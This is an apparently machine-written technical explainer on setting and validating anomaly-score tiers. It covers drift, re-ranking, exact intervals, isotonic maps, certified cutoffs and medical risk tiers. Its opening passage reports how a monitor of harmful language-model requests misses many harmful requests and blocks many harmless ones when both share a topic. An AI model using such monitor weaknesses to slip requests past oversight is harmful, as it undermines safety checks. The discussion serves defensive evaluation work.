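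The harmless requests in the broad test came from XSTest, a collection designed to be challenging. A developer who relied on the broad test would have expected to block about 1% of legitimate requests, but could have blocked more than two-thirds of those from security researchers.

Schwarz used some of the labelled pairs to set a new cutoff and tested it on the rest, but this helped only partly. The average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless requests blocked) was still 22.9% to 32.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. In most pairs the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner, but scores also varied between topics, so no single cutoff worked for all of them.

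The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad test to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs, which gives a rough idea of what re-ranking would do. If the harmful and harmless scores both followed Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a cutoff at the 95th percentile of the new harmless scores would reduce the false alarm rate to 5% but catch only about 18% to 45% of the harmful requests.

For three of the models, Schwarz got much better results with two other scores that, like the Mahalanobis score, allow for the covariance of the activations. These were fitted on a larger labelled collection. With their cutoffs fixed in advance, they caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 12.9% to 25.7% of the harmless ones, though each had blocked only one of 479 harmless requests in the data used to set the cutoff. Classifiers trained directly on labelled same-topic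 pairs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on pairs held out from training. The activations therefore contained the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but extracting it required new labels and a new score.

### Re-ranking on recent data

When the population changes, the easiest response is to replace the reference scores with recent ones, for example from the past month. This requires no weights or labels, and it immediately returns the share of inputs above the 95th percentile to about 5%.

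In the Gaussian example, the 95th percentile cutoff rises from 1.64 to 2.14, which moves about 7.6% of the new inputs from the medium tier to the low tier. If the scores rose because of a new camera that takes equally good pictures, this is an improvement, since the tiers no longer flag ordinary pictures. But if they rose because a worn lens is blurring the pictures, more predictions are put in the low tier even though the predictions may be getting worse.

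Frequent re-ranking can hide a slow change. Suppose scores rise by 0.05 standard deviations a week and the developer re-ranks every week. About 5.5% of each week's inputs would exceed the previous week's 95th percentile cutoff, which is close enough to the expected 5% to look like random variation. After 20 weeks, scores would have risen by one standard deviation, and the original cutoff would flag 26% of inputs.

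Recent data may also contain the anomalies the system is supposed to catch. If 3% of last month's inputs were anomalies that scored above every normal input, the 99th percentile of that month's scores would lie among the anomalies, and two thirds of similar anomalies would fall below the high tier. Araz and Spannowsky simulated a reference set with 5% signal and found that a cutoff meant to flag 5% of normal inputs flagged only 0.9%. This reduced false alarms but made real signals harder to detect. In a test on the collision data with a strong artificial signal, the detection's significance fell from 7.4 to 4.9 standard deviations when the signal that leaked into the reference data rose from 5% to 30% of the amount injected.

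Their weighting method has a related weakness, because it estimates the weights from the score alone. A perfect estimate would make the weighted reference scores match the new scores exactly, including any signal, so the 5% cutoff would flag 5% of the new events however many of them were signals. Strong signals remained visible in their tests, presumably because the weighted reference scores didn't match the new scores that closely.

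A developer can avoid much of this risk by keeping the original reference set alongside the recent one. The recent set then keeps the workload steady, while the original shows how far the inputs have moved. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a way to watch for such movement, called a conformal martingale. It starts at 1, and each new p-value p multiplies it by

ε · p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. On unchanged data these factors average 1, and the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A long run of small p-values makes it grow quickly. The 1% limit is exact only if each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, a condition that p-values from one fixed reference set don't strictly meet.

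The p-values should come from the original reference set, because weekly re-ranking would keep them close to uniform even while the inputs slowly changed. An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the predictions have become worse. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore leave the choice between retraining and recalibration to the developer. The developer can check the predictions against the true answers for a sample of recent inputs before making those inputs the new reference set.

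## Measuring the error rate of each tier with labelled data

A developer needs labels to measure how reliable a tier is, and the simplest method is to count the errors in each tier. With more labels, the developer can also estimate how the error rate changes with the score, or choose the cutoffs by error rate instead of by percentile.

### Counting the errors in each tier

The labelled cases should be ones the developer did not use to train the model, fit the score or choose the cutoffs. If the developer picks a cutoff because few errors fell below it in one sample, the error rate below it will usually be higher in the next sample.

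Suppose a developer labels 1,000 random normal inputs in the running example and finds these errors:

| Tier | Labelled cases | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 95 | 10% | 8% to 12% |
| Medium | 40 | 6 | 15% | 6% to 30% |
| High | 10 | 2 | 20% | 3% to 56% |

The error rate seems to double from the low tier to the high tier, but the intervals overlap so much that all three tiers could have the same true rate.

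These are exact binomial intervals, also called Clopper–Pearson intervals. For k errors in n cases, the lower end L and the upper end U solve

P(Bin(n, L) ≥ k) = 0.025 and P(Bin(n, U) ≤ k) = 0.025

where Bin(n, p) is the number of errors in n independent cases that each go wrong with probability p. Such an interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, however small n is.

The familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small tiers. For the high tier it gives −5% to 45%. If the ten cases had contained no errors, its interval would have been 0% to 0%, while the exact interval would have reached 31%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested both methods on simulated evaluations of language models. Even with 100 questions, the familiar 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson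 interval or a Bayesian one over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. Wilson's formula gives 6% to 51% for the high tier, so the choice between these methods matters much less than having only ten cases.

All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Bowyer and colleagues warn that several questions about one passage of text carry less information than the same number of independent questions. The same is true of several scans of one patient.

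#### Taking more labels from the rare tiers

Scoring an input doesn't require a label, so the developer could score 10,000 inputs and still label only 1,000. About 100 of the 10,000 would be in the high tier and 400 in the medium tier. The developer could label all 100 of the high ones, 300 of the medium ones and 600 of the low ones. If the error rates stay at 20%, 15% and 10%, the interval for the high tier narrows to 13–29% and the one for the medium tier to 11–20%. The interval for the low tier hardly widens, to 8–13%.

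In this sample 12.5% of the predictions are wrong, but that overstates the overall error rate because the sample contains too many cases from the rare tiers. Weighting each tier by its real share corrects this:

0.95 × 10% + 0.04 × 15% + 0.01 × 20% = 10.3%

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used this design on machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The study ranked the translations by a risk score that combined three measurements, one of them the novelty of the source text. It then collected 500 labels in each of several tiers, including these four:

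| Tier | Major errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (top 500) | 28.0% | 24.2% to 32.1% |
| High | 4.6% | 3.1% to 6.8% |
| Medium (middle fifth) | 1.4% | 0.7% to 2.9% |
| Low (bottom fifth) | 1.8% | 0.9% to 3.4% |

The top tier is clearly worse than the rest, but the data can't show which of the bottom two is better. After weighting, the study estimates that 2.9% of all translations, or about 1,363, contain a major error. The top 500 include 140 of these, so about 90% are in lower tiers, which is expected because the top tier is so small. The labels came from a panel of language models, so the figures leave out any mistakes the panel missed.

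### Estimating the error rate at each score

A single error rate per tier treats an input just above the 95th percentile the same as one just below the 99th. The score can't be read directly as an error rate, because a raw novelty score "has no automatic probability interpretation" (*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, 2025). Isotonic regression estimates an error rate for every score, assuming only that the rate never falls as the score rises.

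The usual algorithm sorts the labelled cases by score and starts with each case as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher error rate than the next group up, it merges the two and gives them their average. Take ten cases in order of rising score, with 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one:

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1

The third case is wrong and the next two are right, so these three merge into a group with a rate of 1/3. The sixth and seventh merge in the same way, and the result is

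0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1

In effect, the algorithm builds tiers whose boundaries depend on the observed errors. It also assigns the highest scores an error rate of 100% based on three cases. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes this tendency to overfit when there are few labels. The software used in that paper gives any score outside the fitted range the value at the nearest end, so an input with ten times the highest labelled anomaly score gets the same error rate as the labelled case with that score.

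*An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that with n right-or-wrong labels the map has at most about 0.88 · n^(2/3) different levels, which is 88 for 1,000 labels, so most levels must average over several cases. The paper uses this result to derive a limit on the average gap between estimated and true error rates for new cases. The limit requires the labelled and new cases to be independent draws from the same distribution, but it requires no assumption about how errors depend on the score. It shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes at least 64 times as many labels, although the actual gap may be much smaller.

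This guarantee holds even for a score that is unrelated to errors. The GRAM detector that Krumpl and colleagues tested separated right from wrong predictions on normal images no better than chance. With enough labels, an isotonic map for it would be nearly flat. It would give almost every normal image the overall error rate, which would be accurate but useless for sorting predictions.

#### Labels for "foreign" and labels for "wrong"

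If the labels mark whether each input is out-of-distribution (OOD), the map gives the probability that an input is OOD, not the probability that its prediction is wrong. Rezvani, Moazami and colleagues fitted such a map in *Probabilistic brain MR image transformation using generative models* (2025). They trained three models to convert one type of brain MRI into another, for patients who are missing one of the scans. Each model can generate many versions of the converted image, and the anomaly score is how much these versions differ on average. The normal scans came from healthy people in one collection. The OOD scans had artefacts, tumours or multiple sclerosis lesions, or came from a second collection that includes patients with Alzheimer's disease.

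The table shows how well each score detected OOD scans, and the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency before and after isotonic regression.

| Model | AUROC | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | 0.976 | 0.182 | 0.043 |
| First diffusion model (NCSN) | 0.850 | 0.169 | 0.088 |
| Second diffusion model (DDPM) | 0.421 | 0.449 | 0.249 |

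The map worked well for the first model. The third model's score was usually higher for normal scans than for OOD ones, and a map that never decreases can't reverse that order.

The probabilities also depend on the proportion of scans that are OOD. Rezvani and colleagues balanced the normal and OOD scans when they fitted the map. If the two groups were equal in size, a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that a scan is OOD. In a hospital where 1% of scans are OOD, the same score would mean odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

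A high probability of being OOD also does not mean that the converted image is bad. All three models reproduced a multiple sclerosis lesion fairly well, but they showed a tumour as dark when it should have been bright. The second diffusion model, which made the most accurate conversions overall, was nearly as good on the second collection as on the one it was trained on. On the second collection, its images had a similarity of 91.0 to the real ones (100 would be a perfect match), compared with 92.5 for a model trained on that collection. To estimate the probability of a bad conversion, a developer would have to decide how much similarity is enough, label each converted image as good or bad, and fit the map to those labels.

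### Combining the anomaly score with the model's confidence

A tier system that rejects everything above the 95th percentile ignores how confident the classifier is. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, replace this rule with one set of probabilities that covers both the known classes and an extra class for "unknown":

1. Take fresh labelled data from the normal distribution and find the 95th percentile of the anomaly score.
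2. Change the labels of the 5% of cases above it to "unknown".
3. Fit a curve τ that turns the anomaly score u(x) into a raw output for the new class, choosing the curve that makes the revised labels most probable.
4. Convert all the raw outputs into probabilities together.

With raw outputs f₁ to f_c for the c known classes, the probability of "unknown" is

P(unknown | x) = e^τ(u(x)) / (e^f₁(x) + … + e^f_c(x) + e^τ(u(x)))

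Suppose the anomaly score gives τ = 2 and there are two known classes. If their raw outputs are 4 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 87% and "unknown" gets 12%, so the system answers. If the raw outputs are 1 and 0, "unknown" gets 67% and the system abstains, although the anomaly score is the same.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared this method with the plain 95th percentile rule using four anomaly scores. The table shows error rates for the nearest-neighbour score, which generally gained the most on foreign images. On foreign images, any answer except "unknown" counts as an error.

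| Test images | Percentile rule | Unified calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Foreign classes similar to ImageNet (NINCO) | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| Foreign plants (iNaturalist) | 58.5% | 51.1% |

The method detected more foreign images and performed only slightly worse on ordinary ones, but it missed about half of the iNaturalist images. It made the stated probabilities more accurate on ordinary and foreign images but, with this score, slightly less accurate on corrupted ones.

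One weakness of the combined method is that a very confident classifier can override a high anomaly score. In one region identified in the analysis, the method answers inputs that the percentile rule would reject. This is risky because networks are often overconfident far from their training data.

Another limitation is that "unknown" still means "in the top 5% of anomaly scores". The classifier may have been right about many of the relabelled cases, so the probability of "unknown" isn't an error rate. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz ask whether developers should also relabel the classifier's confident mistakes as "unknown" where a wrong answer is more harmful than no answer. The fit would then use observed errors, but they did not test this change.

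Developers can also use labels to build the score. *LOCUS* (2026) compares a score learned from the size of a model's past errors with an isolation-forest anomaly score, when each is used to accept about 70% of predictions. The learned score left fewer large errors among the accepted predictions on every dataset. A developer with enough labels may therefore do better with a score that predicts error than with tiers based on unusualness.

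### Choosing cutoffs by a limit on errors

A developer can fix an acceptable error rate and search for a cutoff that meets it, instead of fixing a percentile and then measuring the errors. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) develops a method of this kind for systems that return a set of possible answers, such as a list of diagnoses. A setting λ controls the size of the set. The loss for each set could be 1 if the true answer is missing and 0 otherwise, or it could be larger for missing a stroke than for missing a minor condition. The risk is the average loss.

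1. Choose the highest acceptable risk γ and a failure probability δ, such as 10%.
2. For each λ, use labelled data to compute an upper confidence limit on the risk. If the loss is always 0 or 1, this should be the exact binomial limit.
3. Choose the smallest λ for which the limit is below γ, both there and at every larger λ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled data, the risk on new cases will be at most γ. The developer can try any number of settings without a correction for multiple testing, because larger sets never have a higher risk. The method can fail only if the confidence limit is too low at one setting, where the true risk crosses γ, and the probability of that is at most δ.

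Tiers don't always meet this condition. As a developer accepts more predictions, the share of all predictions that are both accepted and wrong can only rise, so the method can limit that share. But the error rate among accepted predictions can go up or down. If a strict cutoff accepts 50 predictions and 5 are wrong, the error rate is 10%. If a looser cutoff accepts 50 more and 1 of those is wrong, the rate falls to 6%. This can easily happen with an anomaly score, because some of the most typical inputs are ambiguous.

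#### Certified answers to medical questions

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) deals with this problem in a system that answers medical exam questions. The system samples eight answers from a language model and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, it looks up more evidence and tries again. On the MedQA dataset, all eight answers agreed on the first try for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. The level of agreement can't identify these errors because it is the same for all 746 questions.

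The researchers therefore score unanimous answers differently. The system searches for evidence against its own answer, shows that evidence to the model, and counts how many of the eight answers stay the same. The score combines this count with a measure of how well the reasons behind the eight answers support one another. This score is not an anomaly score, but the certification step works with any score.

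Wang and colleagues first divide the questions into strata, groups for which they choose separate cutoffs. One stratum holds the questions with immediate agreement and another those where agreement came later. The system never answers questions on which the eight answers fail to agree. For each of the two strata:

1. Consider 20 possible cutoffs, which would answer the best-scoring 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the labelled questions.
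2. For each cutoff, count the answered questions n and the errors E among them.
3. Compute the probability of seeing E errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly the target α, which is P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E).
4. Accept the cutoff if this probability is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The division by 40 allows for 20 cutoffs in each of two strata.
5. Use the accepted cutoff that answers the most questions.

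This procedure works even if the error rate doesn't change steadily with the cutoff, because it tests every cutoff separately and corrects for the number of tests. The correction makes each test stricter. With a target error rate of 15% and 200 answered questions, a cutoff passes only if at most 15 answers are wrong (7.5%). If no cutoff passes, the system answers no questions in that stratum.

With a 15% target, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. These are averages over 50 random splits into calibration and test questions, and the error rate stayed below the target in every split. Answering every unanimous question would also have met the target, because only 13.4% of the answers were wrong. The system abstained so often largely because it had too few labels to prove that answering them all would meet the target. With a larger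 calibration set of 875 questions, it answered 89.2%. With the same set and a 10% target, it answered 21.9%, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong.

Separate strata were essential. A simple percentile cutoff on all MedQA questions produced an error rate of 15.7%, against a target of 10%. The certification procedure found no acceptable cutoff at any target when the researchers applied it to all the questions together, or when they pooled the calibration questions from two exams whose unanimous answers had different error rates.

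The guarantee assumes that, within each stratum, the labelled questions and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues say that a hospital would have to calibrate the system on its own cases and recalibrate it when the mix of cases changes. They tested the system only on multiple-choice questions, with three fairly small language models.

### Tiers based on predicted probabilities

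Many medical risk tiers are based on a predicted probability of disease rather than an anomaly score. A patient with a high predicted risk can be typical of the training data. These tiers are a useful contrast to anomaly tiers because each has a stated rate of disease that a developer can compare with outcomes.

For example, the diabetes screening system *DIASENTINEL* had predictions that averaged 21.3% before adjustment, while the observed rate was 6.0%. The table compares the adjusted predictions with outcomes, and the exact intervals follow from the published rates.

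| Tier | Patients | Average prediction | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,179 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2% to 3% |
| Medium | 1,184 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4% to 7% |
| High | 1,619 | 11.5% | 11.7% | 10% to 13% |

The agreement is excellent, but probably slightly overstated. The table covers 4,982 patients, exactly twice as many as the strict test set. The rest are presumably from the validation data that the developers used to adjust the predictions and choose the cutoffs. All the patients also came from one hospital.

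*An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts kidney injury after coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries that uses an injected dye. The researchers set cutoffs at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of predicted risk among 2,677 patients in Dali, China. To test the resulting tiers, they applied the model and cutoffs unchanged to 1,539 patients at a second hospital, in Baoshan.

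| Tier | Dali, predicted | Dali, observed | Baoshan, predicted | Baoshan, observed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% (3.4% to 6.8%) |
| Intermediate | 6.2% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 9.0% (6.3% to 12.5%) |
| High | 16.9% | 19.4% | 17.5% | 18.9% (14.1% to 24.3%) |
| Very high | 59.1% | 59.7% | 64.2% | 55.8% (49.2% to 62.3%) |

The tiers kept their order in Baoshan, but the 697 patients in the low tier had 34 injuries, well over twice the roughly 14 predicted. This error is hard to see in the overall total, which was only 6% higher than predicted. The very high tier had fewer injuries than predicted, which offset part of the excess in the others. Zhao and colleagues don't establish a cause. The Baoshan patients were older, and one of the model's eight inputs was missing for 83% of them, compared with 44% in Dali.

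Error rates for anomaly tiers, isotonic maps and certified cutoffs can all become outdated, because each describes the population that supplied the labels. Reweighting the old labels helps only under covariate shift, so a new site needs some labels of its own. The first ones should come from the tier that people will rely on without further checks. In Baoshan, outcomes for 200 low-tier patients might have been enough to show that the predicted injury rate of 2.0% was too low. Ten injuries among them, about what the observed rate implies, would give an exact confidence interval of 2.4% to 9.0%.
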